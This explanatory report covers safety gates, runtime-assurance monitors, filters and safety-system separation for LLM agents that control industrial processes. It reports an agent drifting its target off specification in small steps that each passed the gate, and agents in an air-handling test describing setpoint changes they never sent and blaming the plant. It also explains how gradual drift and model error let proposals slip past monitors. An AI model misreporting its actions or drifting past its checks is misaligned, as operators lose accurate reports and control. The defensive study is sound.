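Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, studied a simulated column that separates a mixture of two liquids. The top product should contain 99% of the lighter liquid and the bottom product only 1%. Rosenthal compared four controllers:

- Fixed setpoints: conventional controllers hold the two targets.
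- Model predictive control (MPC): a controller uses a mathematical model to plan several moves ahead, carries out the first and then plans again.
- Ungated agent: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an LLM with openly available weights, proposes new targets every five minutes, and MPC carries them out.
- Gated agent: a gate checks the same agent's proposals before they reach MPC.

Rosenthal compared MPC with the ungated agent at 16 operating points with different feed rates and compositions. The main measure was the difference between the products' actual and specified compositions, added up over an hour.

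The agent did better than MPC when the column started away from its specification and had to reach it. Its 95th-percentile error, the value that 95% of runs stay below, was 58.55, compared with 162.08 for MPC. This version of MPC uses a linear approximation of the column, which becomes inaccurate at some operating points. However, the comparison may be biased towards the agent, because about 416 of its 800 runs on this task failed.

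MPC did far better when the column started on target and the feed then changed, with a 95th-percentile error of 0.38 compared with the agent's 3.90. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than MPC on this task, but by a factor of about two instead of ten. In a smaller test at the normal operating point, Rosenthal had the DeepSeek agent, instead of MPC, adjust the setpoints of the conventional controllers. This worked less well than leaving the setpoints fixed after every kind of feed change. Rosenthal recommends MPC for routine regulation and a gated LLM only when the column needs new targets.

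The gate copies the state of the simulated column and runs it forward for 30 minutes with the proposed targets. The ordinary controllers keep working in this simulation, and the feed does not change. The gate then checks the result against nine constraints, which cover product purity, the amount of liquid at each end of the column, physically possible flows and compositions, and actuator range. If the simulation breaks any constraint, the gate blocks the proposal, uses the last target it accepted and logs the margin for all nine. It also blocks the proposal if the simulation fails to run.

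The gate helped most when the agent abandoned the specification. At one operating point, a 20% increase in feed made the bottom product less pure, and in six of ten ungated runs the agent treated the worsening composition as its new target. With the gate, the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.49 and the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77, though with only ten runs the 95th percentile is close to the worst run. The same thing happened with the top product at another operating point, where the gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 9.48 to 0.60.

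### Slow drift that passed every check

The gate limited this failure but did not prevent it. The bottom product should contain 1% of the lighter liquid, and the gate's limit was 3%. If the agent asks for 1.2%, then 1.5%, then 1.9%, each simulation holds the latest target for 30 minutes and shows a stable column within all nine constraints. The danger comes from the targets the agent will propose later, which these simulations don't include.

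The gate began to block proposals only when the simulated column crossed a limit. By then the last accepted target had also drifted, so holding it kept the product off specification. In the runs Rosenthal examined, the column never returned to within 0.1 percentage points of the specification before the hour ended. In an earlier set of runs, but not in the later ones, the gate rejected some of the agent's attempts to move the target back because the sudden change would have required impossible flows in the simulation.

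Adding one instruction that clarified that the agent should hold the original specification cut the failure from six runs in ten to none. The instruction is easy to add and worthwhile, but Rosenthal tested it on only one model, and it depends on the model following its instructions. A limit on total change from the last human-approved target would also work on a model that ignores them.

### A target exactly on the limit

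Most of the gate's blocks had nothing to do with drift. Of 590 blocks, 534 arose because the target for the top product was 0.99 and the gate's upper limit was also 0.99. The margin is

m = L − y

where L is the limit and y the predicted purity. If the column holds its target perfectly, m = 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. The gate allowed a tolerance of 0.000001 for rounding errors, but no real room for the column to move.

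At an operating point with a low feed rate, the simulated purity rose to 0.990483 within the first six seconds:

m = 0.99 − 0.990483 = −0.000483

This is 483 times the tolerance, so the gate blocked the proposal, even though the agent had asked for exactly the operator's specification. Because this was the agent's first proposal, the gate had no earlier target to fall back on, and the run ended. The same thing happened in all 50 runs at this operating point, although the ungated agent had held the specification there without difficulty.

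A top product that is 0.05 percentage points too pure poses little hazard, but the gate treated every constraint alike. Rosenthal suggests moving the target slightly inside the limit. With a target of 0.989 and the same overshoot, the purity would reach 0.989483, leaving a margin of 0.99 − 0.989483 = 0.000517. The proposal would then pass, but the product would be slightly less pure. Rosenthal has not yet tested this change.

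The results look more favourable when the 590 blocks are sorted by their effect. In 318 cases, the gate replaced a worse target from the agent with the specification. In 221, it blocked a target that already matched the specification and then substituted the specification, which changed nothing. The remaining 51 blocks each ended a run.

Some of the 318 useful corrections were partly lucky. At the normal operating point, three of the four feed changes pushed the purity just over the limit, and the gate blocked 11 of the agent's 12 proposals in each run. This effectively disconnected the agent, which was making things worse, and left MPC to hold the original specification. As a result, the typical error after a 20% drop in feed fell from 0.198 to 0.061.

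Rosenthal also reports that the gate caught 100% of violations, but warns against treating this as a success. The same simulation both made each decision and defined what counted as a violation, so the result shows only that the gate followed its own rules.

### Why the two studies differ

Prediction greatly reduced the worst errors on the column, but adding it to the fixed checks in the chemical plant gave no clear benefit. The difference is most likely due to what happened after a rejection. On the column, MPC kept working towards the last accepted target, which was usually tolerable. In the chemical plant, a fault was already under way, and doing nothing usually led to a stop. A strict gate therefore does little harm when the plant can run well without the agent, but much more when the plant needs help.

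In both studies, the gate's simulation started from an exact copy of the simulated process and used the same equations, so it had no errors in the current state or in how the process behaves. No real plant has this advantage. On the column, the gate blocked proposals over differences of less than 0.001 in purity. A real plant's model and instruments could easily be off by more than that, so the gate would need wider margins, which would cause more false rejections.

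Neither study tested an attacker who adapts to the gate. The agents made mistakes while attempting their assigned tasks, and the 20 bad proposals in the ADMIT test were written in advance. An attacker who controlled the agent could cause slow drift deliberately. The success rates in both studies therefore measure protection against errors, and protection against attack could be considerably weaker.

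In an earlier experiment, sending rejected proposals back for correction did not always produce an acceptable action. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor, and used a simulation to check every proposal. On the reactor, GPT-4.1-mini found an acceptable action in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23.

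The two models differed most when the cooling valve stuck near its closed position. GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two corrections and succeeded in all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four and never recovered after the gate rejected its first proposal. Feedback helped when a proposal contained a correctable mistake, but not when it rested on a misunderstanding of the problem. The agents were told which fault had occurred, so the experiment did not test diagnosis.

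### A gate on real equipment

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) connected LLM agents to a working air-handling plant in South Korea that keeps a test chamber extremely dry. Several research groups use the plant every day. The agents had to bring the chamber's temperature, or the dew point of the air leaving it, into a target range by changing one setpoint.

The gate used fixed rules and no simulation. It checked whether the agent was allowed to change the setpoint, whether the value was in range, and whether a person had recently changed anything. It also limited the size of each step, the total change, and the time between changes. After accepting a command, it read the value back from the plant to confirm the change.

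The agents reached the target range in 12 of 14 runs. The gate refused 25 of their 61 commands: 15 for a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine for exceeding the limit on total change and one for too large a step. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could use, so some refusals were inevitable. In 11 cases, an agent asked to change the chilled water temperature, which may have been sensible because the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting it together with the supply air. The researchers introduced no faults, so the experiment can't show whether any refusal prevented damage.

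A limit on total change like this one could have stopped the drift on Rosenthal's column, but it also interfered with the task. The agents could raise the supply-air temperature by at most 3 °C. Each degree warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so the largest possible rise was between 0.45 and 0.6 °C. The task asked for 0.6 °C, although the target range began at 0.3 °C. One agent kept asking for more after reaching the limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

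In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours but described five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back from the plant. When it noticed that the setpoint was still the same, it blamed the plant. An operator could not have learned from the agent's messages that the changes were never sent, but could have learned it from the gate's log, which contained no commands for that period.

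## What is needed if the agent controls the process directly?

An agent that controls a valve directly needs a simpler, trusted mechanism that can take over before the process leaves its limits. Engineers call this runtime assurance. On Rosenthal's distillation column, the gate could reject most of the agent's proposals with little harm because a conventional controller kept the column running. If the agent replaces that controller, rejecting a command leaves nothing in control of the valve.

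### Deadlines, delay and silence

A controller in a fast loop must send a new command every cycle, sometimes every few milliseconds. Nobody can review these commands, and even an automatic check has to be quick. A late command responds to an outdated measurement. If the process has already reversed direction, the command pushes it further the wrong way, and repeated late corrections can make it swing more and more widely. If no command arrives, a valve under the controller's control stays where it is.

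Large LLMs are too slow for such loops. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a survey of agents for telecom networks, gives typical response times of 200 milliseconds to several seconds for models with 30 to 70 billion parameters on one high-end processor. The network control loops in the survey run every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Tool calls and network traffic add to the delay.

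A model can delay even controllers that don't depend on its answers. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) describes a simulation in which a robot's motor control shared a processor with an 8-billion-parameter LLM and missed 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory only reduced this to 72%, because long stretches of the model's computation still blocked the processor.

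The obvious remedy is to isolate the neural network from the safety-critical software. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divided one chip into two isolated parts. One part runs the neural network. The other, the safe part, reads the sensors, drives the actuators and holds a backup controller. Software and processors for neural networks are built for good average speed, so an output can occasionally arrive much later than usual. If the network misses a deadline, the safe part can switch to the backup without waiting. They tested this on a small rover and on an inverted pendulum, which falls over within moments if control lapses.

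Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that foundation models, which include LLMs, should help with perception and planning but not control equipment directly. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* also describes a split in which the LLM handles slow supervision and conventional controllers handle the fast loops. It points out that the process limits the time available for a decision, however long the model needs. An LLM could therefore control the fan in a barn, where the temperature changes over many minutes. In faster loops, the unverified controller is more likely to be a small neural network, and most experiments so far have used one.

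### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. Simplex was originally designed to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has an unverified controller that performs well but might fail, a verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. An LLM would be the unverified controller, since *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of LLMs in control, lists formal verification of networks that large as infeasible.

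In each cycle, the system goes through these steps:

1. The sensors measure the state of the process, such as its levels, pressures and valve positions.
2. The unverified controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor works out which states the process could reach before the next check.
4. If the backup could recover from all of them, the command goes to the actuator.
5. If not, the backup takes over.
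6. Once the process is well inside its limits again, the monitor can return control to the unverified controller.

The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, and its backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

The third and fourth steps contain the condition for safe switching. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the limits. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep the process in recoverable states from then on. The unverified controller may stay in charge only if

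Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

Here x is the current state, T is the time until the next check, Reach(x, T) is the set of states the process could enter in that time, and R is the set of recoverable states. The symbol ⊆ means every state in the first set is also in the second. Checking only whether the process is within its limits now is not enough, because a heavy robot cannot stop immediately and a valve takes time to close.

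Calculating every reachable state can be slow. A common shortcut is to multiply the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks and keep at least that distance from the edge of R. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, expresses the margin as time instead. Its monitor switches control to the backup if the robot could leave the safe region in less than two check periods. The margin is two periods because the monitor may not check again until the first is over, and the backup then needs the second to act.

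In a Simplex system, the trust boundary is at the monitor. The plant no longer depends on the agent being right, but it still depends on the monitor, the backup, the sensors, the actuator and the process model the engineers used to find R.

### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose an agent controls the inlet valve of a water tank. The tank has a base of 2 square metres, no outflow and a water level limit of 3.0 m. Water flows in at no more than 0.04 cubic metres per second, so the level rises by at most 0.04 / 2 = 0.02 m per second. The monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, and the backup closes the valve, which takes 20 seconds. The sensor can be wrong by 0.05 m.

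The level at which the backup must take over is

L = H − vT − vC/2 − e

where H is the limit, v the fastest rise, T the time between checks, C the closing time and e the sensor error. The closing time counts only half because the flow falls evenly from its maximum to zero. With these figures:

L = 3.0 − 0.02 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 / 2 − 0.05 = 3.0 − 0.20 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 2.55 m

In the worst case, the monitor reads just under 2.55 m and leaves the agent in control, although the true level is almost 2.60 m. The agent keeps the valve fully open, and ten seconds later the water is at 2.80 m. The backup then takes over, and the water rises another 0.20 m while the valve closes, stopping at the limit.

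If the delay grows by 15 seconds, the tank level rises another 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 m before the backup acts, which lowers the takeover level to 2.25 m. The delay could come from a slow network or from a monitor that waits for the agent's answer before acting. Each second of waiting reduces the usable tank height by 2 cm, so the backup should be able to act without a response from the agent. Without the added delay, checking every second instead of every ten would raise the takeover level from 2.55 m to 2.73 m.

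The calculation assumes that the agent might do the worst thing at any moment. The monitor can be less strict if it also reads each command and holds the agent to it until the next check. For example, if the valve is a quarter open and the agent asks to keep it there, the level rises by only 0.05 m in ten seconds. Closing the valve from there takes 5 seconds and raises the level another 0.0125 m, assuming that flow is proportional to opening. The monitor could accept this command at levels up to about 2.89 m.

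### Black-Box Simplex

The classic design doesn't require engineers to analyse the internals of the unverified controller, but they have to prove in advance that the backup works, which is difficult for complicated processes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement, so neither controller's internals need to be analysed.

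Instead of taking over from the agent, the backup planner now takes each command the agent proposes and builds a sequence that begins with that command and ends in a safe state. The monitor checks the whole sequence by simulation or, if there are uncertain disturbances, by calculating all the states that could result. If the sequence passes, the monitor stores it and sends the first command to the plant. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

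Suppose the tank's valve is fully open and the sensor reads 2.40 m. The agent asks to keep the valve open for another ten seconds, and the planner adds "then close it and leave it closed". The predicted final level, including the sensor error, is 2.40 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.85 m, so the monitor accepts. Ten seconds later the sensor reads 2.60 m, and the agent makes the same request. The predicted level is now 3.05 m, so the monitor rejects the new sequence and carries out the rest of the stored one by closing the valve. It would also close the valve if the agent had sent nothing.

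A stored sequence must be permanently safe, which means that the process stays within its limits even if the last command repeats forever. Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with such a sequence and the monitor accepts only permanently safe replacements, the system is safe whatever the two controllers produce. This holds because the plant receives commands only from the stored sequence, and the monitor replaces that sequence only with another safe one.

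A monitor that rejected every command would also satisfy this theorem, but it would make the agent useless. Under a second theorem, the agent keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a way to recover, the planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe sequence. In one simulation, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet (about 460 m) apart.

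This design suits AI agents because it needs no information about how they work. But the monitor has to compute more in every cycle, and its model of the process becomes even more important.

### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the agent's command completely once it becomes too risky. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which measures how much safety margin remains in state x. It is zero or positive while the process is within its limits and negative outside them. At each check, the filter finds the command closest to the agent's request that satisfies

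h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(xₖ)

Here k is the number of the check, xₖ is the state at that check, and xₖ₊₁ is the state that the chosen command would produce by the next check. γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that the process may use up between two checks.

If the process starts within its limits and the condition holds at every check, the margin after k checks is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times the original margin. This is never negative, so the process is within its limits at every check.

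For the tank, h can be 3.0 m minus the level. For simplicity, this example assumes a perfect sensor and a valve that moves instantly. At 2.60 m the margin is 0.40 m. With γ = 0.25, at least 0.30 m must remain after ten seconds, so the level may rise by 0.10 m, which allows an inflow of 0.02 cubic metres per second. The filter halves the flow if the agent asks for 0.04 and changes nothing if it asks for 0.015. With γ = 1, the agent could have the full flow at 2.60 m, but the filter would have to cut it sharply just below the limit. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same choice between a permissive filter and one that intervenes early and gently.

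This simple version fails on a real valve because the valve responds late, and the condition may already have failed by the time the command takes full effect. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) describes a filter that looks several steps ahead, assuming that the command stays constant. In a simulation with a one-step delay, the system stayed within its limits when the filter looked further ahead than the delay.

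They also warn that the process can break a limit between checks, even if it is inside the limit at each one. Rosenthal gives an example from the distillation column in which the true peak was about 2.7 times what the five-minute readings showed.

Filters have two other weaknesses. A good barrier function is hard to find for a complicated process, and a standard filter considers only the current step. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) notes that making the smallest change now may lead to larger ones later. In the worst case, the process reaches a state in which no command the actuator can carry out satisfies the condition.

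### Selectors, and agents beneath them

Process engineers have long used a simpler method, the selector, to rank limits. A selector is logic that receives several proposed commands for one actuator and passes on the largest (MAX) or the smallest (MIN).

Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, explains the method with a cow barn. One fan has to keep carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C, and it runs at 50% when no limit is at risk. Each limit has its own controller. Limits that need more fan go through a MAX selector, and limits that need less go through a MIN selector. When two limits conflict, the selector for the more important one goes last, closest to the fan. Since air quality matters more than warmth here, the logic amounts to

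u = max(u_air, u_hot, min(u₀, u_cold))

where u is the fan speed, u₀ the desired 50%, and the other three are the speeds that the controllers for air quality, high temperature and low temperature ask for. Suppose that on a freezing night the low-temperature controller asks for 20%, the air-quality controller for 35% and the high-temperature controller for 0%. The MIN selector passes on 20%, and the MAX selector then chooses 35%. The barn drops below 5 °C, but the air stays acceptable.

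The ranking can include more limits. Skogestad adds a heater and two emergency limits. If the barn reaches 0 °C even with the heater at full power, the fan slows down and the carbon dioxide is allowed to exceed 1,000 parts per million. If it reaches 3,000, a level that would make the cows sick, air quality takes priority again. The ranking needs no model of the barn and no optimisation.

*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) proposes placing LLM agents beneath such selectors. Each agent replaces one controller and receives only its own variable, its setpoint and its place in the ranking. An orchestrator combines the agents' proposals. It either follows fixed selector rules or is itself an LLM that works more slowly. The fixed rules resolve every conflict between limits according to the ranking, whatever the LLMs write.

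The test covered four simulated days of ventilation in a dairy barn. The agents used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that ran offline on a consumer graphics card. Each agent made a decision every five minutes, 1,152 in all, and wrote a reason for each one for the plant's logbook.

Selectors choose between proposals without checking whether any of them is good. If the air-quality agent asks for 10% when the barn needs 60%, the MAX selector discards that request and uses whatever the other agents asked for. If it asks for 100% without good reason, its request is used, because it is last in the chain. The agent that guards the most important limit is therefore still a trusted component. It would be safer to have conventional controllers guard the limits and let an LLM supply only u₀, the desired speed. Skogestad's rules already allow an operator or an optimiser to set this value, and any controller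 guarding a limit can override it.

### A monitor on a real robot

The most detailed recent test of Simplex used a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave it two backup controllers, one that could recover from more situations and one that drove faster. Over 81,749 cycles, the monitor, which they call the decision module, took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within the robot's control period of 50 milliseconds.

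The monitor is fast because the researchers did the heavy computation beforehand. Verifying a single backup configuration took about 100 minutes on a laptop. During driving, the monitor only predicts the next position and checks whether it lies in a region from which a backup can recover. The slowest observed decision still took 4.13 milliseconds, almost 150 times as long as the average, so a design based on the average would miss deadlines. The measurements also don't rule out a slower decision. Jäger and colleagues say that the gap needs further study.

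The test also shows how an inaccurate model can defeat a sound switching rule. In simulations that used the same equations as the monitor, looking one step ahead was enough. The robot stayed within 1 m in all 4,000 runs, although the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. On the real robot, one step was nowhere near enough. These are the combined results for three backup arrangements on three circular tracks:

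| How far the monitor looked ahead | Times the backup took over | Safety violations | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (1 step) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s (5 steps) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s (10 steps) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s (15 steps) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond. Making the monitor look further ahead compensated for this, but the researchers chose how far by trial and error, so their proof no longer covers the whole system. They suggest building the missing effects into the model instead. In a final test on an urban track, the main controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and the monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the backup took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot strayed no more than 0.41 m. These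 figures exclude the beginning and end of the track, where jumps in the planned path also triggered the backup.

The tank has the same weakness. If its valve stiffens and takes 40 seconds to close instead of 20, an extra 0.20 m flows in, and the water could reach 3.2 m even though the monitor followed its rule. Regular tests of the closing time would catch this. Similarly, the 0.05 m allowance covers ordinary sensor error but not a failed sensor.

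### Conservative limits and repeated switching

Safety margins cost money because they leave capacity unused. The tank's backup may take over at 2.55 m even though the tank can hold 3.0 m, and an owner who allows for a stiff valve loses more capacity. If the backup takes over too often, operators may also be tempted to switch the monitor off.

Part of the loss is avoidable. Jäger and colleagues found that two backups gave the main controller slightly more freedom than one. In simulation with both backups, the robot was on average 0.44 m from its path at takeover, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each backup alone. Bansal and colleagues reduce unnecessary takeovers by giving the AI a second attempt. When a command breaks a limit, their safety layer sends the AI that limit and prompts it for a new command. The backup acts only if the second attempt also fails. This could suit a slow process,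 but a fast loop may not leave time for a second attempt.

Small changes in the reading near the takeover level can also make the system chatter, or switch rapidly between the agent and the backup. Chattering wears out valves and can make the process unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. Safety filters and selectors can chatter too, and Skogestad notes that noisy measurements make chattering more likely. Gradually blending the two controllers' commands gives smoother movement, but the commands can then cancel each other out.

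The usual remedy is to make the conditions for returning control to the agent stricter than those for taking it away. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup stays in charge so that the process can settle. Another option is a gap between the two thresholds. If the tank had an outlet, for example, the backup could take over at 2.55 m and return control only below 2.3 m. Such a gap is easy to add, but it makes the agent wait longer to regain control.

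### Plants that cannot simply stop

Simplex is easiest to apply where stopping is safe. A delivery robot can stand still, and the tank can stay closed for as long as necessary. An aircraft has to keep flying, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross to give people time to intervene.

Chemical plants are often more like the aircraft. A backup controller for Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated reactor would have to keep the feed running to cool the reactor, as the first pressure interlock does. Engineers would also have to show that the controller works from every state in which it might take over, including states where the vent sticks.

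For some processes, no backup sequence keeps the plant safe indefinitely. A backup that relies on a reserve tank holding an hour's cooling water guarantees safety only for that hour. The owner could still use such a backup if an hour is reliably enough to repair the fault or complete a controlled shutdown. If it isn't, or if nobody can say which states are recoverable, the monitor has no sound basis for leaving the agent in charge. The agent should then set targets for a conventional controller instead of driving the actuators itself.

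## Why should the safety system be out of the agent's reach?

The safety instrumented system (SIS) has to work when the operator, the gate and the monitor have all missed a problem, which it can't do if the cause of the problem has also disabled it. An agent that can change both the process and the SIS could create a hazard and remove the protection against it, either by mistake or because an attacker has misled the agent.

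### Layers of protection

Process engineers assume that any safeguard will sometimes fail, so they surround a hazardous process with several. The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's main standard for safety systems, draws these layers as rings (IEC, 2003). The basic control system and its alarms come first, followed by the layers that prevent accidents, including the SIS and mechanical protection, then the layers that limit the damage, and finally the emergency plans of the plant and the community. According to Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems*, engineers add another layer when the existing ones do not reduce the risk enough, a method called layers of protection analysis.

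IEC 61511 builds on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. The second edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2016) kept the first edition's safety integrity levels (SILs). These levels rank how reliably a safety function responds to a demand, which occurs when the process reaches a limit and the function has to act.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
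|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The probability covers the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve. For a simple function, it is roughly

P = λT / 2

where λ is the yearly rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T is the number of years between tests. A shutoff valve that seizes the day after a test can stay seized for almost a year before anyone notices. On average, a hidden failure lasts half the interval. With λ = 0.02 and yearly tests, P is 0.01, the best value in SIL 1. If the plant tests only every two years, P doubles.

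Engineers can claim much less risk reduction for the control system. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, notes that IEC 61511 caps it at a factor of 10. The standard also forbids engineers to assume that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than about once in 11 years (0.00001 times an hour). They can claim better figures only if they build the control system to the safety standard. An agent that adjusts setpoints is part of the control system, so a year without mistakes would not let the owner claim a better figure.

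### The cost of extra demands and lost independence

The expected number of hazardous events a year is

H = D × P

where D is the number of demands a year. With 0.1 demands a year and a failure probability of 0.01, H is 0.001, or one event in 1,000 years. Suppose an agent runs the process closer to its limits and raises the demands to 0.5 a year. H is then 0.005, or one event in 200 years. The SIS is exactly as reliable as before, but the plant relies on it five times as often. To get back to 0.001, the owner would need a failure probability of 0.002, which means replacing a SIL 1 function with a SIL 2 one.

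The calculation changes if the same cause can create a demand and disable the SIS, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, an attacker might use the agent to raise the pressure and bypass the trip that should respond. If c is the share of demands that arrive with the SIS disabled in this way, then

H = D × [c + (1 − c) × P]

With c at 5%, H is 0.5 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01], or about 0.030. The table compares this with some other cases.

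| Case | Demands a year | Share with SIS disabled | P | Hazardous events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Agent raises demands | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Agent raises demands, independence lost | 0.5 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| The same, with a SIS ten times as reliable | 0.5 | 5% | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| Agent halves demands, independence lost | 0.05 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.003 |

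An agent can therefore overuse a safety system that it never touches, but losing the system's independence does more harm. A better SIS hardly helps in the fourth case, because nearly all the remaining events happen when the SIS cannot respond. In the last case the agent halves the number of demands, yet the plant has three times as many hazardous events as it had without the agent.

These demand rates and the 5% are illustrative. Agents prevented some stops in the simulated chemical plant and hastened others, so an agent could raise or lower the demand rate. If demands arrive at random at 0.5 a year, a six-month trial has a 78% chance of passing without any. At 0.1 a year the chance is 95%, so a trial without demands is only weak evidence of which rate applies. The owner would learn more by counting how often the process comes close to a limit with and without the agent.

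### How a plant loses independence

If a control system does not meet the safety standard, IEC 61511 requires enough separation that the safety instrumented system (SIS) still works whatever the control system does. When a safety system also runs ordinary functions, IEC counts them as independent of the safety functions only if neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to them can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The condition on programming access matters because an agent may have that access even when nothing has failed.

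Five shared items can break this independence:

| Shared item | How it can defeat the SIS | A way to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One wrong reading misleads the controller and the interlock | Give the SIS its own sensor |
| Network | An intruder who reaches the controllers can also reach the safety logic | Isolate the safety network |
| Engineering workstation | The computer that changes control programs can also change safety programs | Keep one workstation for the SIS alone |
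| Credentials | One password gives access to both systems | Create separate accounts, none of them for the agent |
| Bypass permission | A user can switch off a trip without changing any program | Require a physical key, a time limit and an alarm |

A shared sensor is especially dangerous because its failure can both cause a hazardous condition and keep the SIS from detecting it. Suppose the simulated reactor's controller and its 4.00 bar interlock shared a pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar too low. The controller would restrict the vent to correct a pressure drop that had not happened, and the interlock would not act until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar. IEC 61511 allows a shared sensor only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

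Plants can't abolish bypasses, because maintenance staff use them to test safety equipment without stopping the process. The standard therefore requires the design to specify how staff will clear each bypass. If an agent that plans maintenance can also set bypasses, it controls whether a trip works. Resets need similar care, because an agent that resets the SIS too early could restart the process with the original fault still present. A plant should route an agent's reset requests to a person.

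*Integrated and Separate* (2017), by an industry group called The 61508 Association, describes four ways to connect the two systems. In an air-gapped design, they share nothing. An interfaced design adds a simple data link. An integrated design puts separate controllers on a common network, sometimes with one engineering workstation for both. A common design runs both systems in the same controller. The association found that integrated designs were becoming more widespread, while common designs were still rare. It also warns that cyber security risks grow with integration.

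Air-gapped systems often come from different suppliers, which gives some assurance against shared faults. Integration has the advantage that a single supplier can deliberately design differences into the hardware and software and have an outside body certify them. But products for all four designs carry such certificates, so an owner can't tell from a certificate whether the agent can reach the SIS. The owner has to trace the plant's own logins and connections to find out.

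### The TRITON attack

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical refinery with malware known as TRITON. The attack did not involve AI, but it shows how far someone can get through shared networks and workstations. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attackers were in the company's office network for at least a year before they gained access to the safety system. The refinery had not properly separated its safety network. The malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

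The plant had an early warning in June 2017, when a safety controller stopped part of it, according to E&E News, which identified the refinery as Petro Rabigh. The supplier's specialists took the controller to their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. On 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again, although the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual. Investigators eventually found that the attackers had compromised at least six safety controllers. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

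The attack caused no physical damage, partly because the malware contained errors. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, as designed. Without those errors, the malware might have stayed hidden until a real emergency. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the attackers wanted the safety system to appear normal while no longer protecting the plant. The indictment charges an employee of a Russian defence research institute and alleges that the group tried and failed to break into a US refinery company in 2018.

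A physical key switch on the controllers limited the damage. E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only controllers that staff had left switched to "program" mode. An agent can't turn a key, so this protection works even if the agent holds every password in the plant. The FBI advises owners to audit the keys and to show operators an alarm whenever a safety controller is in program mode. It also recommends an isolated safety network, engineering workstations that connect to nothing else, and a one-way gateway for programs that need data from the SIS. An agent could use such a gateway to learn that an interlock has tripped.

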